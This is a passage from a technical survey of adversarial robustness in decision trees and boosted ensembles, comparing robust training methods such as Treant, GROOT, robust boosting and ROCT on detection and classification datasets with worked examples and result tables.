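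Such constraints can greatly reduce what an attacker achieves. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested intrusion detectors on network traffic records, allowing only constrained changes. At the largest budget, ε = 0.5, the random forest still detected 99.8% of the altered attacks and XGBoost 99.3%. These figures come from SimBA, an attack that queries the model and tries only the two ends of each feature's permitted range, so it could miss a vulnerable interval between them. A second search, designed for trees, checked for such intervals and found almost no additional evasions. At ε = 0.2, both models still detected 99.7% of attacks under this search.

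Both searches change one feature at a time and might miss evasions that need several changes at once. The paper therefore also tested both ensembles with the exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues, and both remained robust. This is much stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack, and the paper describes the result as surprising. It contrasts sharply with the 2016 results on digits and with those on the phishing detector of Rajhans and Khawarev, whose attacks ignored the relationships between features. But the datasets and models also differ, so the constraints may not explain the whole gap. The percentages also count only detected attacks, not false alarms.

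*Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) examined detectors for the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's electronic components. Its realistic, protocol-aware attacks, which forged messages by altering the meaning of their contents, generally affected tree models more than gradient-based attacks did. In isolated cases, however, gradient-based attacks had success rates above 90% against single trees, random forests and XGBoost. Trees have no gradients to follow, but inputs computed with a neural network's gradients can fool them too. Extra trees, a variant of the random forest that chooses its thresholds partly at random, usually resisted attacks better than the other tree models.

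## Choosing splits that hold up under attack

Ordinary training ignores how close records lie to a threshold, so an attacker can often push them across it. One remedy is to generate evasions and add them to the training data, as Kantchelian and colleagues did with their hardened boosted trees. Those trees became more robust only to L0 attacks. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) suggest that this is because the vulnerable trees from the first rounds of boosting stay in the ensemble. Each round adds evasions of the current model, but only later trees learn from them.

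Robust splitting protects every tree by changing how the training algorithm chooses its tests. Chen and colleagues give an example with ten points that have two features. A threshold on the second feature classifies eight points correctly, so ordinary training would choose it. But every point lies close to that threshold, so an attacker who can shift each point slightly can make all ten predictions wrong. A threshold on the first feature classifies only seven points correctly, but the attacker cannot change any of those seven predictions. Splitting on the first feature therefore gets one fewer point right without an attack but raises accuracy under attack from 0% to 70%.

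### Records that the attacker can move

Suppose that the attacker can change every feature by up to ε. For a candidate test x_f ≤ v, the training records at the node then form three groups:

- Records with x_f ≤ v − ε go left whatever the attacker does.
- Records with x_f > v + ε go right whatever the attacker does.
- All other records are movable, which means that the attacker chooses their side.

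Changes to other features do not affect this test, so the algorithm can ignore them here. For the rule-based attacker, the movable records are those it can move across the threshold by applying its rules within its budget.

A robust learner scores each candidate split as if the attacker had placed the movable records as harmfully as possible, and it picks the split with the best worst-case score. The attacker can place k movable records on the two sides of a split in 2ᵏ ways, which is over a million for 20 records. The learner would have to search these placements for every threshold of every feature at every node.

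Gini impurity and information gain depend only on counts, so records with the same label are interchangeable. The attacker only decides how many movable records of each class go left, which makes the search much smaller. A split is useful if it sends different shares of the positives and the negatives to the left. Chen and colleagues proved that any move that brings these shares closer together without overshooting lowers the gain. If the shares are equal, both new groups have the same mix of labels as the old one, and the gain is zero.

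In the earlier example of six positives and five negatives, the split sends four positives and one negative to the left and the rest to the right, which lowers the Gini impurity by 0.108. If the attacker can move only the four positives on the left, the best attack moves three of them to the right. The share of positives going left then falls from 4/6 to 1/6, while the share of negatives stays at 1/5, and the gain drops to 0.001. Moving the fourth positive as well would leave a single negative on the left and raise the gain to 0.060.

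### Trying four attacks instead of all of them

For trees that use information gain, Chen and colleagues search for the placement that brings the two shares closest together. The time per split grows with the square of the number of records. Boosted trees are harder because their records are not interchangeable. Record i has its own values g_i and h_i, the first and second derivatives of the loss at the ensemble's current prediction. With G and H for the sums of these values over a group, XGBoost scores a split as

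S = ½ · [G_left² / (H_left + λ) + G_right² / (H_right + λ) − G² / (H + λ)] − γ

where the last G and H cover the whole node, and λ and γ are the penalties on complexity. Finding the placement that minimises this score is a hard integer problem, so the robust version of XGBoost tries only four:

1. Every movable record stays where it is.
2. All movable records go right.
3. All movable records go left.
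4. Every movable record switches sides.

The method treats the lowest of the four scores as the worst case. This takes constant time per candidate, so training stays fast enough for datasets with millions of records. But the true worst case may be a placement between these four. In the example with eleven records, the first and third placements give a gain of 0.108, and the other two give 0.060. The method would rate the split at 0.060 and prefer it to one with a secure gain of 0.03, although the attacker can reduce its gain to 0.001.

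Despite this gap, the method worked well on some data. Chen and colleagues trained ordinary and robust boosted ensembles on eleven datasets. For five of them, they could compute the average L∞ distance to the nearest evasion exactly, with the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
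| Digits 2 and 6 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |
| Breast cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| cod-rna | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |

On the digits, the large gain in robustness came with practically no loss of accuracy. On the last two datasets, the robust models gained little robustness and lost 8.5 and 2.1 percentage points of accuracy. The average distance does not reflect this loss because it covers only records that the model classifies correctly. The robust ensembles also had deeper trees on three of the five datasets, since some needed more depth to match the accuracy of the ordinary ones. Using shallower trees did not replace robust splitting, since ordinary ensembles on the ten-digit MNIST data remained much easier to evade than robust ones at every depth tested.

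### Choosing the leaf values with the attack in mind

Calzavara and colleagues, whose learner is called Treant, object that the four placements stop being representative once an attacker knows about them. The loss under attack can exceed the largest of the four losses, so a tree can look safer in training than it is. Calzavara and colleagues also criticise the four-case method for fixing an attack first and then finding the best leaf values for it, whereas a real attacker chooses the attack after seeing the leaf values.

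Treant solves both problems together. For a given test, it looks for the two leaf values y_left and y_right that minimise

L^A = Σ ℓ(y_left, y) + Σ ℓ(y_right, y) + Σ max{ℓ(y_left, y), ℓ(y_right, y)}

The first sum covers the records that always go left, the second covers those that always go right, and the last covers the movable ones. Each movable record contributes the larger of its two possible losses, so the algorithm doesn't have to list the 2ᵏ placements. If the loss ℓ is convex (bowl-shaped, like the squared error), the whole expression is convex too, so a numerical solver can find its minimum without getting stuck in a local one.

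The seven records used to illustrate loss under attack show how this works. Their true values of feature p are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the attacker may change p once, by up to 1 in either direction. The test p ≤ 1 normally sends the records at −2, −1 and 0 left and the four at 2 right. The attacker can move only the record at 0 to the other side.

The ordinary tree, with leaf values −1 and 2, has a loss of 2 that rises to 5 under attack. Treant chooses −1.5 and 1.6 instead. These are the averages of the two groups with the 0 on the right, and the loss under attack is

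0.5² + 0.5² + 1.6² + 4 × 0.4² = 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.56 + 0.64 = 3.7

The attacker still prefers to push the 0 to the right, because its error would be only 1.5² = 2.25 on the left.

### How a further split can help the attacker

Before it splits the two branches further, Treant puts each movable record in the branch where it causes the larger loss. The right branch therefore receives the 0 along with the four 2s. A second feature, q, which the attacker cannot change, offers a good way to divide them. The test q ≤ 3 separates the 0 and one of the 2s from the other three. The averages of the new groups are 1 and 2, and if the 0 stayed in the right branch, the total loss would fall from 3.7 to

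0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.5

But the attacker has no reason to push the 0 to the right any more. Its error there is now only 1, compared with 2.25 on the left, so the attacker leaves the record alone. The loss under attack is then

0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 1 = 3.75

The split looked like a large improvement but made the tree slightly worse, because the right branch was built around an attack that the new split made unattractive.

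Treant avoids this with a property called attack invariance, which requires that the attack assumed at an earlier node remains one of the most harmful after every later split. The algorithm enforces it by passing constraints down the tree. After the test on p, the error of the 0 must stay at or above 2.25 in the right branch and at or below 2.25 in the left one. The leaf for q ≤ 3 may therefore no longer predict 1. The best permitted value is 1.5, and the loss under attack becomes

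0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3

The losses without an attack show what this protection costs:

| Tree | Leaf values | Loss without attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one test | −1 and 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Robust, one test | −1.5 and 1.6 | 3.39 | 3.7 |
| Unconstrained second test | −1.5, 1 and 2 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Constrained second test | −1.5, 1.5 and 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each constraint leaves fewer options for later splits. Treant also tests a feature at most once on each path if the attacker can change that feature. A second test would require knowing both how much of the budget the attacker has used on a record and how far the attacker has moved the feature's value, and Treant tracks only the budget.

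In a random forest, Treant trains every tree as if the attacker could spend the full budget on that tree alone. A real attacker has one budget for the whole forest, and a change that fools one tree may not fool the others. The training therefore overestimates the attacker, which is safe but may reduce accuracy.

### Treant against an attacker with a budget

Calzavara and colleagues compared forests of Treant trees with the four-case method and hardened boosting. In hardened boosting, they replaced the original greedy attack with an exhaustive one. They used the census, wine and credit data with the attack rules described earlier, and added a set of 47,580 programs for malware detection. There, the attacker could add calls to three system functions, for 20 units each.

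The table shows accuracy and ROC AUC under attack at the highest budget, which was the same in training and testing. ROC AUC is the chance that a model gives a random positive record a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing yields 0.5.

| Dataset | Hardened boosting | Four-case method | Treant forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 79%, 0.79 | 74%, 0.53 | 84%, 0.89 |
| Wine | 70%, 0.76 | 65%, 0.71 | 73%, 0.80 |
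| Credit | 78%, 0.62 | 81%, 0.72 | 81%, 0.74 |
| Malware | 88%, 0.94 | 94%, 0.97 | 95%, 0.97 |

Treant clearly did best on the census and wine data. On the census data, the four-case method fell below the 75% that a constant prediction would achieve. Its results on wine were erratic, with an AUC of only 0.55 at a budget of 60, even though the attacker was weaker than at a budget of 100. On the credit and malware data, however, the four-case method nearly matched Treant. The original preprint made it look much weaker on the credit data, giving its AUC as 0.61 instead of the journal version's 0.72.

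The features each model used help explain these results. On the credit data, Treant and the four-case method made almost no use of the features the attacker could change, while hardened boosting relied on them heavily. On the wine data, only Treant made little use of residual sugar and volatile acidity, both of which the attacker could lower. It still used alcohol content, which the attacker could raise, because that feature was too informative to leave out. Much of Treant's robustness thus came from avoiding features the attacker could change rather than from choosing better thresholds.

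Treant also worked well when the assumed attacker budget was wrong. Its forests trained for a much weaker attacker did almost as well against the strongest attacker as those trained for the strongest. The performance of the other two methods varied unpredictably with the attacker budget assumed in training.

### A formula for the worst placement

Vos and Verwer describe a faster learner, GROOT, in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. Like Chen and colleagues, they grow the tree greedily and score each split by its worst case, but they compute the worst-case Gini impurity with a formula instead of a search.

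Suppose that only the positives can move, for example because they are the fraudulent payments. Let L₀ and R₀ be the numbers of negatives on the left and right, L₁ and R₁ the numbers of positives that always go left and right, and M the number of movable positives. The most harmful number of movable positives to place on the left is

x = (L₀ · (R₁ + M) − L₁ · R₀) / (L₀ + R₀)

This is the value at which equal shares of the positives and negatives go left. In the example with eleven records, L₀ = 1, R₀ = 4, L₁ = 0, R₁ = 2 and M = 4, so

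x = (1 × 6 − 0 × 4) / 5 = 1.2

GROOT checks the whole numbers on either side, 1 and 2, and finds that 1 is worse for the learner. The attacker leaves one positive on the left and moves three to the right, the placement that the four-case method missed. If the formula gives a value below 0 or above M, the worst case is whichever of the two is nearer.

If both classes can move, many placements make the shares equal, and these placements form a straight line when you plot movable positives against movable negatives. GROOT takes the point on this line that requires the fewest moves. Vos and Verwer proved that the impurity is a concave function of the two numbers, shaped like an upside-down bowl, so no placement off the line gives a higher impurity.

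GROOT also considers more thresholds than ordinary training. If a record has the value 3.3 and the attacker can move it by 0.2, the learner tries thresholds at 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5, because the attacker can move the record only across thresholds between 3.1 and 3.5. This gives up to three candidates per record, but the formula takes constant time for each, so training time still grows as n log n, where n is the number of records, as it does for ordinary trees. *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (2022) lists the same rate for GROOT and n² for Treant. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) attributes Treant's longer running time to the solver it runs for each split.

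GROOT's user can set separate limits on how far each feature can be raised or lowered, and can specify that only one class attacks. This suits spam filtering, where spammers want their messages to pass as normal but ordinary senders have no reason to make theirs look like spam. However, GROOT has no limit on the total change across features, so it cannot represent an attacker who must choose which features to change.

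Another setting, ρ, is the share of attackers who will try to evade the model. With ρ = 0.3, the algorithm treats only 30% of the records within reach as movable. This should improve accuracy on ordinary inputs and reduce robustness, but the main experiments all used ρ = 1.

### GROOT and Treant on fourteen datasets

Vos and Verwer trained single trees with at most four levels of tests on 14 small and medium-sized datasets. The attacker could change every feature by up to 0.1. For a single tree, they could compute adversarial accuracy exactly by checking every leaf within reach of each test record. The table shows three of the datasets and the average over all 14:

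| Dataset | Ordinary | Four-case method | Treant | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 34.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Spam emails | 34.0% | 84.3% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| Sonar signals | 4.9% | 33.6% | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| Average of 14 | 55.9% | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.9% |

All three robust learners did much better than ordinary trees. The differences between the three were small, and many are uncertain because results varied by several percentage points across the five test splits. On the sonar data, even Treant's 50.0% was no better than always predicting the more common class, which is right at least half the time when there are two classes. On two other datasets, however, ordinary trees did as well as any robust method. Vos and Verwer attribute this to features whose values lie more than 0.1 apart, which prevents the attacker from pushing records across the thresholds between them.

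Treant beat GROOT on four datasets. Vos and Verwer suggest that Treant's attack invariance may be the reason, since GROOT does not stop later splits from making better attacks possible. The trees had only four levels of tests, which left few opportunities for such attacks, so deeper trees would have tested this weakness more severely.

The test used an L∞ attacker, but Treant was made for an attacker with a budget. Vos and Verwer had to express the fixed L∞ distance as attack rules and change Treant's code so that each rule applied only once per feature. Without this change, Treant's results were poor. The experiment therefore shows that GROOT can match Treant against an L∞ attacker, but not whether it can do so against one with a budget.

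GROOT was about 100 times faster than Treant on average, and up to 1,000 times faster on some datasets. The 2021 conference version, which also covers forests and images, reports training times of seconds to minutes where earlier robust learners took hours. Calzavara and colleagues had found a much smaller gap between Treant and the four-case method, which runs about as fast as GROOT. Treant took about three times as long on the wine data and nearly the same time on the credit data. The two studies used different code and attackers, and Treant's running time depends heavily on the attack rules.

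### An independent comparison

The developers of each method ran these experiments themselves. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared the methods without proposing a new one. They used six datasets: Wine with 178 records, Ionosphere (radar signals) with 351, German credit with 1,000, and samples of at most 10,000 records from the Adult census data, a malware dataset and a payment fraud dataset.

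Earlier studies had mostly picked the size of the attacker's changes by hand. Gerlach and colleagues instead looked for the size ε at which attacks on an ordinary random forest succeed about 10% of the time. They define the success rate as

η(ε) = 1 − adversarial accuracy / ordinary accuracy

Their algorithm trains a forest, uses the exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues to measure η for a first guess of ε, then adjusts ε and repeats. It stores the smallest successful change for each record so that it need not attack every record again in each round. They chose a low target because large changes would be easier to detect. The resulting values of ε ranged from 0.00015 for the fraud data to 0.06 for the German credit data.

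This search can be slow because the exact program's running time grew roughly exponentially with the depth and number of trees. On the larger datasets, deeper trees were vulnerable to smaller changes, but the number of trees made little difference. Gerlach and colleagues therefore suggest running the search on a forest with a tenth of the trees, which was 10 to more than 1,000 times faster in their tests.

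For the main comparison, they tuned each method for both ordinary and adversarial accuracy, and let the tuning choose the ε used in training. Each method had 48 hours per dataset for tuning, training and verification on a single processor core. The table gives the median adversarial accuracy and the time to train the final model once. Robust Boost is a robust boosting method, and "four-case" refers to the approximation of Chen and colleagues:

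| Dataset | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Four-case forest | Four-case boosting | Treant forest | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 86%, 0.08 s | 86%, 0.40 s | 88%, 0.48 s | 87%, 0.24 s | 77%, 539 s | 83%, 11 s |
| Ionosphere | 83%, 0.15 s | 92%, 0.53 s | 88%, 0.28 s | 80%, 0.29 s | 88%, 2,905 s | 90%, 36 s |
| German credit | 70%, 0.04 s | 69%, 0.57 s | 71%, 0.15 s | 70%, 0.37 s | 66%, 1,443 s | 72%, 15 s |
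| Adult | 84%, 0.27 s | 84%, 0.63 s | 85%, 0.89 s | 85%, 0.35 s | timed out | 85%, 287 s |
| Malware | 41%, 0.62 s | 58%, 3.2 s | 57%, 4.1 s | 46%, 14 s | timed out | 60%, 442 s |
| Fraud | 10%, 0.32 s | 76%, 2.5 s | 73%, 2.2 s | 41%, 3.1 s | timed out | 78%, 2,823 s |

Treant took between 9 and 48 minutes on the small datasets, over 1,000 times as long as GROOT, and could not finish on the three large ones. Forests trained on data with random noise, a simple baseline, also produced no results on those three. Gerlach and colleagues conclude that GROOT forests and four-case forests offer the best combination of robustness and training time. The four-case approximation thus did better in forests than its theoretical weakness would suggest, but it was much less robust in boosted ensembles on the malware and fraud data.

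Robust training made a large difference on only two or three of the datasets. On Wine, German credit and Adult, an ordinary forest tuned for robustness did about as well as the robust methods. Some of the high scores may come from models that mostly predict the larger class, a problem that Gerlach and colleagues had hoped tuning would prevent.

The attack's strength also varied more than intended. On the fraud data, the ordinary forest's accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, a success rate of 87% rather than the intended 10%. On Adult, it fell from 85% to 84%, a success rate of about 1%. The fraud results therefore reflect a very severe attack on the ordinary forest, while the Adult results give little evidence of which method is most robust.

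### Fast training does not mean fast verification

Gerlach and colleagues also measured how long the exact program took to verify the finished models. The times ranged from about 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, and on each dataset the slowest model took roughly 100 times as long as the fastest. They found no correlation between training time and verification time.

Ordinary boosted trees and four-case boosted trees were the fastest to verify. GROOT forests, four-case forests and ordinary forests took about ten times as long. GROOT and four-case forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Treant's verification was faster than its training, by up to 1,000 times on Ionosphere, but in most cases this did not make up for the slow training.

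Verification time matters even to someone who doesn't need a proof for the final model, because tuning for adversarial accuracy requires training and verifying a new model for every combination of settings. For a GROOT forest that trains in half a second, the solver may take up most of the tuning time. Gerlach and colleagues suggest verifying fewer records or using an approximate verifier during tuning.

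The comparison does not show how much of the difference in verification time came from how each method chooses its splits, because tuning had also given the models different depths and numbers of trees. Larger ensembles take longer to verify whatever the training method.

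## Training boosted ensembles and whole trees for worst-case accuracy

Robust splitting makes each test harder to exploit, but an attacker has to fool the finished model. The attacker may be able to move a record into any of several leaves of the same tree, and the model may sum the outputs of hundreds of trees. Several training methods therefore try to directly reduce the errors that a whole tree or ensemble makes under attack.

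### Adding evading inputs at every round

Adversarial boosting is the simplest of these methods. Kantchelian and colleagues tried it on their handwritten 2s and 6s. Each round of boosting had three steps:

1. For each of the 11,876 training images, use symbolic prediction to change up to 28 of the 784 pixels so that the current ensemble's output moves as far as possible towards the wrong digit.
2. Add the altered images, with their correct labels, to the original ones.
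3. Train the next tree on this doubled set, then discard the altered images.

The limit was 28 pixels because so few changes cannot make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. Over 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million altered images, but never more than 24,000 at once. The trees needed six levels instead of four to reach an acceptable error rate. The finished model misclassified 0.20% of the test images, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary boosted model.

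An attacker had to change more pixels to evade the hardened model than to evade any of the seven standard models. But under the L1, L2 and L∞ distances, the hardened model was easier to evade than the ordinary boosted one. A likely reason is that the attack used in training changed a few pixels by any amount, so the model never learned to resist small changes to many pixels.

The gain is also less certain than the loss. The exact solver had not finished after a day on the hardened model, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best evasions it found within an hour. Closer evasions may exist, and they would reduce the gain under L0 and further worsen the results under the other distances.

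### Putting every possible attack into the loss

Adding altered copies can also unbalance the training data. Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (*Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, 2019) considered loan applicants who earn less than $50,000 and want a model trained on census data to predict a higher income. Only low earners attack, so adversarial boosting adds copies only of low earners, and the model learns to predict low incomes too often.

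Their alternative keeps one loss term per record and puts all the altered versions of the record into that term. This is possible because the candidate thresholds, and therefore the grid cells, are known before training. One representative z per cell is enough, since predictions are constant within a cell. The loss for a record is

log Σ exp(ℓ(h(z), y)), summed over the representatives z that the attacker can reach

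This is a smooth approximation of the largest loss, so ordinary gradient boosting can minimise it. For example, if three altered versions have losses of 3, 1 and 0.5, the formula gives 3.20 instead of 3, and the worst version contributes 82% of the gradient.

The table shows the results against the strongest attacker. Precision is the share of "high income" predictions that are right, recall is the share of high earners that the model classifies correctly, and F1 combines the two. Recall stays the same under attack because high earners do not attack.

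| Training method | Precision, no attack | Precision, attack | Recall | F1, no attack | F1, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 76.3% | 62.5% | 63.5% | 0.693 | 0.630 |
| Adversarial boosting | 84.2% | 82.2% | 50.5% | 0.631 | 0.626 |
| All attacks in the loss | 76.4% | 65.3% | 66.3% | 0.710 | 0.658 |

Calzavara and colleagues prefer their method because it has the best F1 score with and without an attack. A lender might disagree, because 35% of the model's "high income" predictions were wrong under attack, compared with 18% for adversarial boosting, and a bad loan can cost more than a missed customer. The method also has to list every representative, and their number multiplies with each feature the attacker can change. The experiment covered only one dataset.

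### An exact worst case for one-split trees

If every tree in an ensemble is a stump, meaning it has only one test, the ensemble's worst case can be computed exactly without listing attacks. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) showed how to do this for an attacker who can change every feature by up to ε.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let F(x) be the sum of the stumps' outputs. The prediction is right if the margin y · F(x) is positive. The worst-case margin is

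G(x, y) = min y · F(x + δ), over all δ with |δ_k| ≤ ε for every feature k

and the model withstands every permitted change exactly when G is positive. Each stump uses one feature, so the stumps fall into groups by feature. Let F_k be the sum of the stumps that test feature k. The attacker can choose the change to each feature independently, so the minimum of the sum is the sum of the minima:

G(x, y) = Σ_k min y · F_k(x_k + δ_k), over |δ_k| ≤ ε

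F_k changes only at its thresholds, so checking one point in each interval within the attacker's reach is enough to find each minimum. With T stumps, the whole calculation takes time proportional to T log T, mostly for sorting the thresholds.

Take two stumps on the same feature. The first outputs +1 if x is at least 0.4, the second outputs +1 if x is below 0.6, and both output −1 otherwise. A positive record has x = 0.5, and the attacker can change x by up to 0.2:

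| Value of x after the attack | First stump | Second stump | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to just below 0.4 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.4 to just below 0.6 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The worst-case sum is 0. The attacker can make either stump output −1, but not both at once.

### A bound for deeper trees

A deeper tree tests several features, so its output no longer splits into one part per feature. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore use a bound that treats each tree f_t separately:

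B(x, y) = Σ_t min y · f_t(x + δ) ≤ G(x, y)

Finding each tree's minimum only requires checking the leaves that the attacker can reach. If B is positive, the prediction is safe. If B is zero or negative, the prediction may still be safe, because B is calculated as if the attacker could use a different change against each tree.

For the two stumps above, each tree's worst output is −1, so the bound is −2. The true worst sum is 0, because both trees would output −1 only if x were below 0.4 and at least 0.6 at the same time. If we add a third stump that tests another feature and outputs +1 whatever the attacker does, the true worst sum becomes 1, so the prediction is safe. But the bound is −1, which is too low to prove it.

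For training, Andriushchenko and Hein use the exponential loss, exp(−y · F(x)). It falls as the margin rises, so the worst-case loss is at most exp(−B). When a new tree f joins the ensemble, the bound on a record's loss becomes

exp(−B(x, y)) · exp(−min y · f(x + δ))

The first factor acts as the record's weight while the new tree grows. A record with B = −2 has a weight of 7.4, and one with B = 2 has a weight of 0.14. Each new tree therefore focuses on the records that the current ensemble cannot yet be shown to protect.

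Within a tree, the algorithm chooses the two leaf values of each split to minimise the sum of these losses, assuming that every movable record goes to the side where it does more harm. This problem is convex, as in Treant. The algorithm then prunes the finished tree, because a record may reach several branches and a split that helps one branch can make the total worse. Pruning guarantees that every new tree lowers the bound on the total training loss. Training time grows as n² for n records, compared with n log n for XGBoost.

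The table shows adversarial accuracy for ensembles of four-level trees. Andriushchenko and Hein computed it by adapting the exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues. The last column gives the share of test records for which the bound alone proves that the robustly boosted model is right under every permitted change.

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary | Altered inputs added | Four-case method | Robust boosting | Proved by the bound |
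|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 19.0% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 59.7% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 62.4% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 10.4% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 0.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Robust boosting had the highest adversarial accuracy on these datasets and on the three others in the comparison. On the diabetes data, however, its 64.3% is no better than always predicting the more common class, which makes up about 65% of the records. Robust boosting also lowered ordinary accuracy on the diabetes data from 77.3% to 72.7%, but on the digits only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

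The bound was much tighter than the stump example suggests, but only for robustly trained models. For the ordinary digit model, it certified none of the predictions as robust, although 10.4% were both correct and robust according to the exact program. Training against the bound favours ensembles for which it is nearly exact. Even for stumps, where Andriushchenko and Hein could train on the exact worst case, training on the bound gave almost the same adversarial accuracy in about a quarter of the time.

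In the digit images, more than 80% of the pixels are fully black or white, with a value of 0 or 1. The robust model placed nearly all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, so changing one of these pixels by 0.3 cannot move it across them. The ordinary model and the model trained on altered inputs often placed theirs close to 0 or 1.

Andriushchenko and Hein also compared their trees with the provably robust neural networks of the time. On images of clothing, 76.8% of the trees' predictions were provably correct under attack, compared with 69.3% for the best network in the comparison. The best network did better than the trees on images of digits (92.0% to 87.5%) and on small colour photographs (32.0% to 25.3%).

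### Boxes drawn from the attacker's costs

A single ε for every feature suits image pixels better than the features used to detect fraud or spam. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one behind the four-case method, let a security expert set the limits. The expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, considering how much money the change would take, whether it would break the attack, and whether it would attract attention.

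Each rating stands for a permitted change, as a share of the feature's maximum. Cheap changes get more room than expensive ones, so the perturbation set is a box with sides of different lengths:

x_j may become anything from x_j − l_j to x_j + h_j

Their main case is a model that detects spam links on Twitter. The links pass through chains of redirections before reaching a harmful page. Adding domains to a chain costs a spammer almost nothing, while shortening the geographical distance the chain covers is expensive because it means moving servers. Lowering the number of tweets from an account is nearly free, but raising it has a medium cost.

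Chen and colleagues also replaced the four-case method with a greedy search for the worst placement of the movable records. The search first puts the immovable records on their own sides, then puts each movable record, one at a time, on whichever side gives the split a worse score. In the earlier example with eleven records and four movable positives, the search puts the first positive on the left and the other three on the right. This lowers the gain to 0.001, the true worst case, while the lowest gain the four-case method finds is 0.060.

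The greedy search has no guarantee either, because later records can make an early placement a poor choice. But Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on every split evaluated for four datasets, and the greedy search found a more harmful placement for 88% to 99.7% of the splits and a less harmful one for at most 8.6%.

With the same ε for all features, the new method's average L∞ distance to the nearest evasion was 1.25 times that of the four-case method for boosted trees and 1.7 times for random forests. The boosted comparison somewhat favours the new method, since Chen and colleagues tuned its ε but kept the published settings for the four-case method. The largest gain for forests, on the ijcnn1 data, is also misleading. That forest had 92.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for a constant prediction, and it was hard to evade because it rarely predicted the smaller class, whatever the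 input.

For the spam links, Chen and colleagues trained 19 models with different boxes on about 296,000 links. The total cost of evading the best model was 10.6 times that of evading an ordinarily trained model. Larger boxes generally lowered accuracy and did not always raise the cost of evasion, so the box size needs tuning.

The cost in this result is a weighted sum of the changes, and the weights come from the same expert ratings as the box. If the box allows a cheap feature to change twice as much as another, each unit of change to the cheap feature counts half as much. The factor of 10.6 therefore depends on the ratings being right and does not measure what spammers would have to pay.

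### Searching for the best whole tree

All these methods still grow each tree greedily, and on some data every greedy learner fails. If the positives fill the top left and bottom right quarters of a square and the negatives fill the other two, any first split leaves an even mix on both sides and so seems useless, although two levels of tests can separate the classes perfectly. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer show that GROOT and Treant both fail on this pattern. Their alternative, ROCT, chooses all the tests and leaf labels of a tree together.

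Training for the worst case normally contains two nested problems: the learner minimises a loss that the attacker maximises. For a single tree, ROCT removes the inner problem by counting errors instead of using a smooth loss. The attacker can cause an error on a record exactly when at least one leaf within reach predicts the wrong class. The task is then to

minimise Σ_i e_i, where e_i = 1 if any leaf that record i can reach has a label other than y_i

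A solver can treat the training of a whole tree for worst-case accuracy as one problem. The variables describe the feature and threshold of each test and the label of each leaf. They also describe whether each record can go left at each test and whether it can go right, which are both true if an attacker can move the record across the threshold.

The paper illustrates this with three records, A = (0.2, 0.2), B = (0.5, 0.8) and C = (0.8, 0.3), and an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2. B and C have the same label and A has the other. A test of whether the first feature exceeds 0.5 always sends A left and C right, but the attacker can send B to either side. The left leaf has A's label, so B counts as an error. The tree can then test on the left branch whether the second feature exceeds 0.5. A always fails this test and B always passes it, so every leaf that B can reach has the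 right label.

The solver's running time can grow exponentially. In the experiments, it proved optimality mostly for trees with up to two levels, and on a few datasets for trees with up to four. If stopped early, it can return the best tree found so far. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) reports results for eight datasets, with three attack sizes for each and 30 minutes of training per tree. The best version started from a GROOT tree and reached an average adversarial accuracy of 73.5%. GROOT on its own was at most 1.5 percentage points behind. Treant averaged 69.2%, partly because a constant prediction replaced it whenever it ran out of time. An ordinary tree reached 38.8%.

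### The highest adversarial accuracy that any model can reach

Some errors under attack are unavoidable. If two records have different labels and the attacker can turn both into the same input, no model can classify both correctly. Vos and Verwer use such conflicts to calculate a limit on accuracy under attack that applies to every kind of classifier.

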